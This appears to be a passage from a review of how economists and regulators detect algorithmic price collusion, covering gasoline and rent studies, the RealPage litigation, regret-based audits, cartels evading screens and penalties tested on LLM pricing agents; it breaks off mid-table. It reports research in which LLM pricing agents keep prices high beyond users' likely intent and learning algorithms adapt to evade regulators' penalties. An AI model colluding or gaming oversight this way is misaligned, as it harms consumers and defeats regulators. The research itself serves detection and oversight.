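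The weakest part of the study is how the researchers identified adopters. In the 2021 version, 13,133 of 16,027 stations had a significant break in at least one behavior. If a station had one break in each of the three behaviors, all in random weeks over three years, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other about 15 percent of the time. The study labeled 21 percent of stations as adopters. Many stations had fewer than three significant breaks, and the concentration in 2017 is unlikely to be chance. Quite a few labels could still be wrong, though random mislabeling would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

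A mistake that affected a whole brand would be more serious. Suppose a brand told its stations in 2017 to change prices more often and aim for higher margins, without buying any AI. Its stations would show breaks at the same time and their margins would rise, and the instrumental-variable estimate would wrongly count the increase as an effect of algorithms. Using local broadband quality as another instrument partly addresses this problem, and it gave broadly similar results. Without an instrument, adoption had a negligible association with margins, so the finding depends heavily on the instruments.

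It is also uncertain which software the stations used. A trade magazine reported that a program from the Danish company a2i Systems became available in Germany in the summer of 2017, but the company told the researchers it had never been active there. Even if the adopters all used AI, nobody knows whether competing stations had the same program. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review that covered the study's early version, noted this gap and rated the evidence "weak positive." The later results for markets with two and three stations strengthen the case that something softened competition, but they don't identify the program responsible.

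### Rents and the RealPage litigation

Rents are harder to study than gasoline prices because apartments differ and each one changes tenants only occasionally. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected property managers' adoption decisions by hand, so they didn't have to guess who used pricing software. Rents in buildings with the software rose more than those in neighboring buildings during booms and fell more during slumps, as one would expect from better forecasting. But rents also tended to be higher where more landlords used the software, which is consistent with coordination, and the software could be having both effects.

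The Justice Department based its allegations against RealPage, about confidential data and the one-sided rule for recommendations, on evidence about the software. A study of rents could not have shown either one, and could at most have given investigators a reason to ask for that evidence.

The renters' own lawsuit has now largely ended. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a federal court had approved the settlement of nearly $360 million. It covers people who rented at properties licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group), the settling defendants deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, and the court did not decide who was right. Because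 the sum was negotiated, it is a poor estimate of how much renters overpaid.

Government cases have produced more settlements. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, agreed to pay nine states $7 million. Two other landlords reached settlements worth $9.3 million with the District of Columbia, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. RealPage has argued that its settlement with the federal government also resolves the states' claims. A group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

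The litigation may still help future research on rents, because the settlement website has a property list that may show which buildings had licenses. Economists would then not have to infer this from rents, as the German team had to infer adoption from gasoline prices. They would still need to know when each landlord started using the software and how often the landlord accepted its recommendations.

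### Why a high price has several explanations

When several causes can produce the same data, the data alone do not identify the cause. Economists call this an identification problem. A high price set by an algorithm has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it | Why the evidence may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Higher costs | Prices rise but margins do not | The overseer doesn't know each firm's costs |
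| Better demand forecasts | Sellers without competitors gain too, and prices fall sooner in slumps | Few sellers have no competitors |
| Poor learning | A seller could profitably cut its price without provoking retaliation | No seller tries it |
| Tacit collusion | Rivals quickly punish price cuts, then prices recover | Price cuts may be too rare to study |
| Explicit collusion | Messages or witnesses reveal an agreement | Prices can look the same as under tacit collusion |

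Margins may rise for more than one reason at the same time. In the 2021 gasoline paper, adopters without local competitors earned higher margins on their least profitable days, and their highest prices fell. That suggests the software helped them follow wholesale prices and avoid overcharging by mistake. The software could have done this at every station while also discouraging price cuts at stations with local competitors. If so, an overseer who attributed the whole increase in margins to collusion would overstate the harm.

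Cost shocks are the easiest explanation to check in gasoline markets, because wholesale prices are available every day, but they are much harder to check for apartments, where insurance, repairs and mortgage costs differ from building to building. Poor learning is difficult to distinguish from tacit collusion in any market. In a simulation, researchers can force one firm to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate. An overseer has to wait for a new competitor, a software failure or a change of ownership to cause a cut. Even then, retaliation would not show whether the firms had agreed on it. Jason Hartline and colleagues have proposed testing instead whether a seller passed up more profitable prices.

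### When competitors share a model

Prices may also move together because competitors use the same software. Suppose ten landlords each forecast demand with a separate model, and each forecast is typically 5 percent too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the ten forecasts is typically off by about 1.6 percent. If all ten landlords use the same model, they share the same error, and the average is typically off by the full 5 percent. When that model overestimates demand, all ten landlords set their rents too high at the same time, without having agreed to do so.

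Such a mistake could last longer than one landlord's. If only one landlord asks too much, that landlord's apartments soon sit empty, but tenants have fewer places to go when rents are high everywhere. The model may then overestimate the rent tenants will tolerate. Wu and Zeevi's sellers made the same error when their prices moved together. Wu and Zeevi also cite Cao and Hu (2026), who show that a shared AI model can produce prices above competitive levels.

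Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied the general problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using the example of employers who rank job applicants. Each employer may do better by adopting a more accurate algorithm, but employers may make worse hires overall if they all adopt the same one. The model concerns hiring, so it doesn't predict how much shared software would raise prices, but it explains why correlated decisions can do harm even when every firm has a good reason to choose the software.

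Two honest bidders that share a forecasting model could also fail Bajari and Ye's independence test, because the model's errors would make their bids correlated. If the overseer knew which firms used which model, it could compare firms that share one with similar firms that don't. A stronger correlation among firms that share a model would suggest that the model is the cause, but the overseer still couldn't tell whether those firms chose the same supplier in order to coordinate.

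### How far price data got in each case

German gasoline prices are fairly good evidence of harm, since drivers paid more in markets where every station seems to have adopted pricing software. They are weaker evidence that the software caused the harm, because the researchers used the same prices to infer which stations had adopted it. The prices did not show which program any station used or that anyone broke the law. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the companies they mention.

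For American rents, the evidence of harm is more mixed, because some of the increases are consistent with better forecasting. Linking rents to the software required records of who had adopted it, which were not in the rent data. Information about RealPage's role and the rules its products allegedly followed came from the investigation and the lawsuits. The renters' settlement left the legal question undecided.

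Misalignment is difficult to judge even in the laboratory. Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximize long-run profit, and the agents did so very well. But a user might not have wanted them to do it by keeping prices high to avoid a price war. The prices would be the same whether a shop owner who gave that instruction was delighted or horrified by how the agents followed it.

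## Testing whether a pricing algorithm competes

A high price has several possible explanations, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking whether the seller charged close to its most profitable price, given what customers wanted and what rivals charged. A colluding seller passes up profit that a competing seller would earn by undercutting its rivals, and an auditor can look for that lost profit.

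The missing-bids test for public contracts uses similar reasoning, but the analyst has every bid and can work out whether a different one would have won. An analyst can't tell from a shop's prices how many customers would have bought at another price, so Hartline and colleagues need records from the pricing algorithm itself.

### Calibrated regret

Calibrated regret is how much more a seller would have earned by consistently replacing each price it set with the best alternative to that price. The replacement has to be the same every time the seller charged the original price, so the auditor cannot pick out single days with hindsight. Over *T* rounds of pricing,

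calibrated regret = (1 ÷ *T*) × largest possible sum of [(*q* − *c*) × *x*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)]

Here *p* is the price the seller charged in a round, *q* is its replacement, *c* is the cost of one unit, and *x*(*p*) is the number of units the seller would sell in that round at price *p*. For each *p*, the auditor chooses the *q* that makes the sum largest. The auditor can keep the original price, so regret is never negative.

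Suppose a hotel charges either $100 or $140 for a room that costs it $40 to provide. The table gives invented data for six nights, including how many rooms the hotel would have sold at the price it did not charge.

| Night | Price charged | Rooms sold at $100 | Rooms sold at $140 | Gain from the other price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | 50 | 20 | +$1,000 |
| 2 | $140 | 40 | 30 | −$600 |
| 3 | $140 | 60 | 20 | +$1,600 |
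| 4 | $140 | 40 | 20 | +$400 |
| 5 | $100 | 30 | 10 | −$800 |
| 6 | $100 | 40 | 20 | −$400 |

On the first night the hotel made $100 on each of 20 rooms, or $2,000. At the lower price it would have made $60 on each of 50 rooms, or $3,000. Replacing $140 with $100 on all four nights gains $2,400, despite the loss on night 2. Replacing $100 with $140 on the last two nights loses $1,200, so the auditor leaves those prices unchanged. The calibrated regret is $2,400 ÷ 6, or $400 a night.

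This measure allows for side information, meaning whatever a seller knows about demand that the auditor does not. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and Hartline and colleagues do not count it as collusion when the hotels raise prices on the same nights.

A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example of why this measure is too lenient. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and customers value each product at between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can recognize customers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, matching its rival.

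The first seller then earns about 0.178 per customer, while the best single price would earn about 0.177, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would earn about 0.191 if it undercut its rival by charging 0.60 wherever it had charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found that the simpler measure can fail even without side information. In their example, one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm into charging high prices much of the time, yet neither seller has best-in-hindsight regret. The problem may be smaller in markets with many sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a 2010 result that the market price in a basic pricing game approaches the competitive price as the number of sellers grows, provided every seller meets the simpler standard.

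If every seller's calibrated regret is close to zero, no seller could gain much by replacing any of its prices, given what the others charge. Economists call this a correlated equilibrium, and Hartline and colleagues treat it as the competitive outcome.

### How the audit works

For every round, the seller must record the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability that its algorithm would have chosen each possible price. It does not have to hand over its code or its side information. If a hotel charges more during conferences, the auditor sees a group of nights with a higher price and checks whether that price was good for those nights.

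The probabilities let the auditor estimate what the seller would have sold if it had always charged a given price. Suppose the hotel's algorithm picks $100 with 20 percent probability and $140 otherwise. Over 1,000 nights, it charges $100 about 200 times. If it sells 50 rooms on each of those nights, the auditor divides 50 by 0.2 and counts each night as 250 rooms. The other 800 nights count as zero. The average over all 1,000 nights is 50 rooms a night, which is what the hotel would have sold at $100. This works even if demand varies, because the algorithm chose at random which nights would get the lower price.

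Because the seller's costs may be unknown, the auditor calculates the regret for each cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest figure, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

The regulator also sets a tolerated level of regret, *r*. A seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than 2*r*. The margin is large when the record is short or the algorithm rarely tries some prices, so a seller cannot pass by revealing too little. A seller whose regret is above 2*r* at every plausible cost will very probably fail, and one whose true regret is below *r* will very probably pass if there is enough data. The verdict applies only to the recorded period, so a seller that picks at random between a competitive program and a collusive one can pass whenever it picks the competitive one.

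The amount of data that guarantees this accuracy is

rounds = 2 × ln(2*k*² ÷ *α*) × (*k* × highest price ÷ *r*)² × (1 ÷ *m* + 1)²

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *α* is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, and *m* is the lowest probability the algorithm gives any price. The table sets *α* at 5 percent.

| Possible prices | Lowest probability | Tolerated regret (share of highest price) | Rounds |
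|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 2 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 49 million |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 6.8 billion |

A hotel that set one price a night would need more than 5,000 years to reach even the first figure. The requirement is this large partly because the mathematics is cautious, but the pass rule includes the same caution in its margin of error, so even a seller with no measured regret would need about a quarter of these rounds to pass. Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales, and they leave reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

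A seller whose algorithm doesn't experiment enough can have it pick a price at random in a small share of rounds. Trying each of ten prices in 1 percent of rounds takes up a tenth of all rounds. In the worst case, this adds regret equal to a tenth of the highest price, which is twice the tolerated level in the last row, so the experiments alone could make a competitive seller fail the test.

### Prices a seller never tries

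The 2024 audit requires the algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. Many competitive sellers would not meet that condition. A shop might always charge $2.99 rather than $3.00, or avoid prices it knows from experience are hopeless.

The 2025 version drops the requirement and tests pessimistic regret, which is the highest regret consistent with the data. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes sales at that price would have matched sales at the nearest lower price the seller did try. Sales could not have been higher, because customers don't buy more when the price goes up. For the shop that never charges $3.00, this assumption adds at most a cent of regret per sale. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought.

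More algorithms can pass under this rule, since a seller may skip prices as long as its regret is low even under the worst assumption about those prices. The rule doesn't help a colluding seller that never experiments with lower prices, because the auditor will assume that a price cut would have won the whole market. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more permissive and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

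### What the regulator must know about costs

Giving a seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs can hide collusion. The hotel in the example has a regret of $400 a night if a room costs it $40. If a room cost it between $64 and $70, the hotel's regret would be zero, because the profit on each room at a lower price would be too small to make filling more rooms worthwhile. A regulator who thought any cost from $30 to $70 was plausible would have to pass the hotel.

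Hartline and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. Two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 let simple Q-learning programs set their prices for a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs, the programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost, twice the example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 when calculated with an assumed cost of 0.30. The seller would therefore pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.30 plausible, even though nobody had entered a false cost into the program.

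That comparison leaves out the margin of error. The sellers had 19 possible prices and experimented in 1 percent of rounds, so by the formula above they would have needed more than 100 trillion rounds to pass the full audit. The simulation shows how a regulator who doesn't know the costs can reach the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't show that the audit is practical with a million rounds.

Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. Where many sellers use software from one supplier, the regulator could also require the software to log the costs sellers enter. Both versions of the audit assume that each seller's cost stays constant. This assumption doesn't suit gasoline stations well, because their wholesale price changes daily.

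### High prices without threats

Pricing algorithms in experiments often learn to punish price cuts, but forbidding such threats may not be enough to keep prices competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high without them, even when one seller has low calibrated regret.

In the main model, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Customers will pay up to 1 and buy from whoever is cheaper. With 100 possible prices, competition would push the price down to 0.02 or less. The first seller uses a learning algorithm with low calibrated regret. The second ignores the first and draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round, so it cannot punish the first seller.

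The second seller can choose those probabilities so that the first seller gains nothing by undercutting it. Suppose that in about 37 percent of rounds it charges a price of 1, and in the rest it charges between 0.37 and 1, favoring lower prices. With the right spread, a first seller that charges *p* is cheaper with probability 0.37 ÷ *p*, so it earns an average of *p* × 0.37 ÷ *p*, or 0.37, at any price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 the most profitable, and the algorithm learns to charge it.

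The first seller then wins the 37 percent of rounds in which the second charges 1, and earns about 0.37 per round. The second wins the other 63 percent at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically. They also prove that prices stay well above the competitive level whenever the first seller uses such an algorithm and the second does at least as well as it would with random prices. However, the price level they prove in general is only a small fraction of the monopoly price, so 0.74 is what a skillful second seller could achieve, not a typical result.

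Neither seller could do appreciably better by switching to another algorithm, so the arrangement is stable. The first seller would pass the audit, although it earns as much from the high prices as the second does. Passing therefore shows that a seller responded well to its market, but not that the market was competitive.

Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the second seller. Its rival charged just under 1, so the second seller could have undercut that price in every round and earned nearly 1 instead of 0.37, which puts its regret at about 0.6 per round. These high prices cannot last if both sellers have to pass the audit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that prices become competitive when both sellers have low calibrated regret.

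The second seller could object that undercutting would not have been profitable, because the first seller's algorithm would soon have cut its price in response. Calibrated regret deliberately excludes such reactions. Hartline and colleagues regard it as collusive to keep prices high because of how rivals would respond, even if no one has made a threat. Their reply is convincing if the regulator audits every important seller. If the regulator exempted sellers that use a fixed price schedule instead of a learning algorithm, it would exempt the seller responsible for the high prices.

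Failing the audit does not prove collusion either. Hartline (2026) points out in a later review, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, that a seller who deliberately leads the market to high prices looks the same as one who charges too much out of ignorance. He calls both uncompetitive and leaves open whether the first is colluding. A new shop with low introductory prices could also fail, because the audit counts only each round's profit, not the customers who come back later.

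Hartline and colleagues would still let regulators prohibit algorithms that fail the audit, because good ones are readily available and a business has no sound reason to use a bad one. That argument is fair for a large online retailer but much weaker for a small shop, which might fail only because it makes too few sales to show whether its algorithm is good. For a small shop, a failed audit should at most be a reason to investigate further.

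The main alternative to testing is to stop algorithms from exchanging information, as some recent American laws and bills attempt to do. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a complete ban would also restrict competitive algorithms. They prove that, in some games, a player with low calibrated regret must earn more than any single fixed action would have earned. It can do that only if its choices vary with what its opponent is doing, so those choices carry valuable information. The proof relies on specially constructed games, which they concede may not be typical of real markets, but it does show that a rule against all implicit communication would be too broad. They prefer tests on data from actual use, with legal protection for algorithms that pass and closer scrutiny of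 software suppliers that pool competitors' data.

### Why public prices are not enough

The audit needs more than market-level data. An overseer might get each seller's sales from firm-level outcome data, but the probabilities with which the algorithm chose each price come from its decision records, which only the seller or its software supplier has.

Without the probabilities, an auditor can misjudge regret even with good sales data. In the hotel example, the hotel charged $100 only on quiet nights, when it sold an average of 35 rooms. On the first four nights, it would have sold 47.5 rooms a night at $100 and earned $2,850 a night, instead of the $2,250 it made at $140. An auditor who applied the 35-room average to those nights would estimate that the hotel would have earned only $2,100 a night at $100, and would conclude that $140 was the better price. For the last two nights, the auditor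 would use the average of 22.5 rooms sold at $140 and estimate that the hotel would have earned $2,250 a night at that price, instead of the $2,100 it made at $100. The auditor would therefore put the hotel's regret at $50 a night instead of $400, and attribute it to the last two nights instead of the first four.

The auditor can sometimes estimate the probabilities by pooling a seller's prices over a period, provided that the algorithm changes its behavior slowly. For an algorithm with ten prices and a million rounds, the guarantee from Hartline and colleagues allows an error of about 4 percentage points, even if no probability changes by more than one in a million per round. That error is too large to usefully estimate the probability of a price the algorithm charges 1 percent of the time. They also have no test for whether the algorithm changes slowly.

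An auditor who has only public prices cannot calculate regret, which requires sales and costs as well. To audit German gasoline stations, for example, the auditor would also need to know how much each one sold. Without these data, the auditor would have to assume how customers respond to prices, and the verdict would depend on that assumption. If the auditor assumed that the hotel would have sold 37 rooms a night at $100 on the first four nights, instead of the true 47.5, the hotel's regret would appear to be zero.

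## How firms adapt to a screen, and which screens survive it

A firm that knows how an authority screens its market can change its prices or bids to avoid being flagged. Harrington and Imhof argue that a clever cartel can weaken most screens this way but not make them useless, because hiding costs money. For example, cartels that sell to industrial buyers often raise prices gradually, probably to avoid making the buyers suspicious. A cartel that phases in a 20 percent increase evenly over two years gives up about half of the extra revenue it could have earned in that time. To hide completely, it would have to leave prices alone, which would defeat the purpose of colluding.

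This is convincing for a screen that compares prices with a reliable benchmark. But most screens measure something else, such as how widely bids are spread or whether bids follow costs, and a cartel may be able to change these patterns without giving up much profit.

### A cartel whose bids followed costs

Members of the road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino adopted a three-page written agreement in December 1998, which Imhof and colleagues later used to reconstruct how the cartel worked. Until March 2005 the members rigged nearly every road contract in the canton. They met weekly to assign each contract to one firm and settle what everyone would bid. They chose the winner mainly by how much work each firm already had and how close it was to the site, both of which also affect what a job costs. Every firm had to calculate a full bid of its own. The losers then raised theirs if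 necessary, but under the agreement they had to be able to justify each item and were supposed to avoid identical amounts.

Contracts therefore tended to go to firms with low costs. Imhof and colleagues trained algorithms to pick the winner from the two lowest bids in each tender. Algorithms that used measures of cost were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those that used measures of whose turn it was to win. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

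The researchers also ran Bajari and Ye's tests for independence and exchangeability on pairs of firms, for both the cartel years and the year after the cartel collapsed.

| Pairs of firms that failed | Cartel years | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| At least one of the two | 47 of 103 (46%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

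The paper's summary lists 60 pairs as failing at least one test in the cartel years, but 17 and 34 add up to only 51. The summary seems to have swapped two rows, and the last line of the table corrects for this.

More than half of the colluding pairs passed both tests. Pairs were even more likely to fail after the cartel ended than during it, although the 40 tenders from the post-cartel year are too few for a reliable comparison. Wallimann and colleagues report in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) that Imhof had already complained in 2017 that the tests missed too many pairs in Ticino. They add that the tests need data on individual firms, which an authority may struggle to get before it opens an investigation.

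Meanwhile, the cartel was raising prices by at least 45 percent. Officials who compared the bids with their own engineers' cost estimates would not have noticed. While the cartel lasted, the lowest bids were close to the estimates or above them, and after it collapsed they were about 30 percentage points below. The engineers had probably based their estimates on earlier bids, so the cartel's prices had become the benchmark.

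This cartel gave up very little profit to look competitive, because giving each job to a low-cost firm increased the members' combined profit and also helped their bids pass tests based on costs. The members can't have been trying to beat Bajari and Ye's tests, which appeared in 2003, more than four years after the agreement. The cartel did have to charge high prices to make money, as Harrington and Imhof's argument requires, but high prices expose a cartel only if somebody can compare them with a benchmark that the cartel hasn't influenced.

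Statistics on the spread of bids did better. The Swiss cartel that Imhof described in 2017 operated in Ticino. Its losing bids were close together and well above the winning bid. Algorithms trained on such statistics classified at least three-quarters of tenders correctly, even after Wallimann's team added simulated honest bids to the rigged ones. The cartel ranked its bids by cost, but the gaps between them probably didn't reflect differences in cost, because the losers had to bid safely above the chosen winner.

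Imhof and colleagues think simple bid screens would probably have exposed the cartel. But its members had no reason to disguise the spacing of their bids, since the Swiss authority did not start developing such screens until 2008. A cartel that knew about them might have told some of the losers to bid closer to the winner.

### How a screen can help a cartel

When firms adapt to a screen, it can become less effective or even enable collusion. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which firms can collude only because an authority is looking for structural breaks.

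To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two firms bid for a series of contracts. The buyer pays up to $100 for each, and the work costs the firms nothing. Contracts come up so rarely that a firm values a dollar from the next one at only 40 cents today. If both firms always bid $100 and win equally often, each expects $50 from the current contract, $20 in today's money from the next, $8 from the one after that, and so on, for a total of about $83. A firm that bids $99 instead is certain to win the current contract. Even if the other firm retaliates by bidding zero forever, $99 now is better than $83. Neither firm can trust the other, so collusion fails and the price falls to zero.

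Suppose the authority announces that after the third contract it will check for a lasting change of more than $10 in the winning bid. If it finds one, it will investigate both firms, at an expected cost of $200 each. The firms agree to bid $100 for the first two contracts and $90 for the third. If either breaks the agreement, both will bid zero from then on. The table shows what a firm can expect to make, valued at the time, from keeping to the agreement and from undercutting by $1.

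| At the time of the | Keep to the agreement | Undercut by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| First contract | $77 | $67 |
| Second contract | $68 | $19 |
| Third contract | $45 | −$111 |

Undercutting is no longer profitable because it sets off a price war, which looks like a structural break and leads the authority to investigate every firm. The third bid is $90 because the screen allows no larger drop in price, and a bid even a dollar lower would trigger an investigation. If the firms keep to the agreement, they pass the screen and the buyer pays $290 for work it would otherwise have got for nothing.

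Cyrenne (1999) and Harrington (2004) had already shown that a cartel can use the threat of an investigation to discipline its members in markets where authorities investigate large and rapid price changes. The example is extreme, since the firms know exactly what the authority will test and when. But many authorities and economists do treat a sudden fall in prices as a sign that a cartel has collapsed, so cartel members have some reason to fear such a fall.

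### Safe tests

The structural-break screen backfires because a firm cannot ensure that it passes. If its rivals start a price war, it fails too, even if it bids honestly from then on. Ortner and colleagues therefore recommend safe tests, which competitive firms pass with probability approaching one as data accumulate, whatever their costs and information. They call a firm competitive if each of its bids is the most profitable response to the others' bidding in that auction, without regard to later auctions. A safe test must pass such a firm even if all its rivals are colluding.

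They prove that safe tests have almost no downside when there is enough data and the test is far enough in the future. Such tests do not make new kinds of collusion possible, because a firm that leaves a cartel can bid competitively and expect to pass, so its former partners can't use the authority to threaten it. This requires a test that covers only a recent period, or one that weights recent bids enough that a former member can clear its record. The second option comes from the online appendix to *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and Kawai, 2025). Safe tests also do very little harm to honest industries, since the chance of a false flag shrinks toward zero.

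A test could meet both conditions by never flagging anyone, so Ortner and colleagues also show that a safe test can break up a cartel. Their test flags firms that lose too many auctions by a small margin. Suppose preparing a bid costs a firm 3 percent of the buyer's maximum price, which is similar to estimates for highway contracts in California. The firm will bid only if it expects to earn that back, so its profit on a contract it wins must be at least 3 percent of the maximum price. Lowering its bid by 0.3 percentage points would cost it at most a tenth of that profit, so it should have done so if that would have won it many more contracts. A competitive firm should therefore lose by 0.3 points or less in at most about 10 percent of auctions.

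Two colluding firms with the same costs would make the most money by always bidding the maximum, but then every auction would be a tie. To pass the test, they must sometimes let the winning bid fall, which makes collusion less profitable. If they were only just patient enough to collude before, they now stop. The proof doesn't cover more patient firms, which may be able to keep colluding at somewhat lower prices. It also assumes that the buyer cancels any auction with a single bidder, since otherwise the two firms could avoid ties by taking turns to stay out.

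The test needs a lot of data. If the authority flags a firm only when more than 30 percent of its auctions are near-ties, the researchers' formula guarantees a false positive rate below 1 percent after about 230 auctions. The busiest firm in the Ticino cartel submitted 160 bids in just over six years. The true error rate would probably be lower than the formula's upper limit, but a small firm could easily bid too few times in a decade for the authority to be sure.

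Ortner and colleagues also consider which existing screens are safe.

| Screen | Safe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Structural breaks | No | An honest firm's bids also change abruptly when its rivals have a price war |
| Exchangeability | No | An honest firm may bid differently against a cartel, and a cartel can make a defector fail |
| Independence | Yes, on Bajari and Ye's assumptions | The unexplained part of a firm's bids is unrelated to its rivals' if they don't communicate |
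| Coefficient of variation and relative distance | Probably not | They judge whole auctions, not individual firms |
| Firms taking turns | Probably not | A cartel can bid so that an honest firm seems to be taking turns too |
| Firms taking turns, in near-ties only | Yes | Recent wins should not affect who wins a near-tie |
| Too many near-ties | Yes, if bids are costly to prepare | A competitive firm would cut its bids slightly |
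| Missing bids | Yes | A competitive firm would raise its bids slightly |

Safety limits only false positives. The independence test is safe, but it missed 86 of the 103 colluding pairs in Ticino. An unsafe test may still be harmless. For example, some screens flag firms whose losing bids don't respond to changes in cost. An honest firm facing a cartel might fail such a screen, but it could always pass by letting its bids follow its costs, so the cartel couldn't use the screen as a threat.

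An authority can make any screen safe by flagging only firms that also fail a safe test. It could run a quick screen for high prices across an economy, then apply a safe test only to the firms that screen flags. This would also reduce false positives, which outnumber the real cartels caught by most screens when cartels are rare, but it would miss every cartel that passes either test.

These results depend on the authority being right about which circumstances are possible. For example, if preparing a bid cost nothing, competitive firms might tie often and fail the near-tie test. The missing-bids test needs no such assumption. The theory also covers only sealed-bid auctions in which the same firms meet repeatedly and understand the tests. Nobody has proved similar results for rents or gasoline prices. The nearest equivalent for pricing software is Hartline and colleagues' regret audit, which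 a competitive seller will very probably pass given enough data, but which requires the seller's own records.

Safe tests would also make an authority's success hard to see. In the model, any cartel that survives has learned to pass them, so the authority gets almost no flags, just as it would in an honest economy.

### Did bidders in Japan adapt?

To argue that firms do adapt to screens, Ortner and colleagues examined about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between May 2007 and October 2009. As in the other Japanese data, near-ties were rare, and hardly any winning bid was close to the city's maximum price. A cartel trying to avoid screens for bunched bids would produce both patterns.

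It would also fail the missing-bids test. To pass both tests, the cartel would have to arrange a believable number of near-ties, which would raise the risk of the wrong firm winning by accident.

The researchers call their evidence suggestive, and that seems right. They don't compare bids from before and after an authority introduced such a screen, so they can't show that the screen caused the gap. They also cite their own related work, which attributes the gap to a mediator coordinating the cartel's bids. The chosen winner in any cartel also wants some distance from the next bid, whether or not anyone is screening. The evidence of adaptation is firmer in merger control, where companies have bunched their acquisitions just below the size at which regulators look more closely.

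### Secret screens and published ones

Authorities disagree about whether to tell firms how they screen. Some keep their screens secret because they fear that cartels would adapt to avoid detection. Others, according to the OECD, publicize them, hoping that worried firms will stop colluding or confess. Publicity may help even if cartels adapt, because coordinating around a screen takes more work and probably makes a cartel less efficient.

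Keeping a screen's method secret offers limited protection, since most methods come from published research. A cartel with a competent economist could guess that the authority looks at the coefficient of variation. It would have more trouble guessing the threshold, the period covered or the markets in the sample, so an authority could announce that it screens and keep those details secret.

Whether an authority should publish a screen probably depends on the screen. The two firms in the structural-break example could exploit the authority only because they knew what it would test, so publishing that screen would be a mistake. Screens for bunched bids are also easy to evade once a cartel knows the threshold. An authority has much less reason to keep safe tests secret, because the proof that they don't help cartels already assumes that firms know about them. The proof also holds if the test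 date is random, so the authority can publish the method without saying when it will use it.

### Penalizing AI agents for high prices

Pricing software can adapt to a penalty without anyone intending to evade it. A program that maximizes profit after penalties will tend to settle on prices that keep the penalty low, and those prices may still be above the competitive level.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested such a penalty in the simulated market that Fish and colleagues had used, where the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Garra also reused Fish and colleagues' two prompts, the first of which had led to higher prices.

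Garra based the penalty on a 2005 model by Harrington. In that model a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The simulated regulator first measured how far prices had risen toward the monopoly level:

overpricing = (average price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

If prices were steady and overpricing had averaged more than 0.2 over the last 25 rounds, the chance of detection in each round was

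chance = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average overpricing − 0.2)

Below 0.2 the chance was only 0.02, and a recent price increase raised it. Each agent also built up damages, which faded by a tenth per round:

damages = 0.9 × previous damages + 0.15 × (own price − competitive price) × units sold

Every round, the regulator multiplied the chance by the damages and subtracted the result from each agent's profit. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula.

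Garra compared the penalty with two other measures. One was a sentence in the prompt warning that a regulator was monitoring the market. The other was a third seller that charged random prices close to 1.47, which lowered the competitive price for the two agents to about 1.39. The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds, with seven runs for each prompt.

| Measure | First prompt: price | Runs above competitive price | Second prompt: price | Runs above competitive price |
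|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
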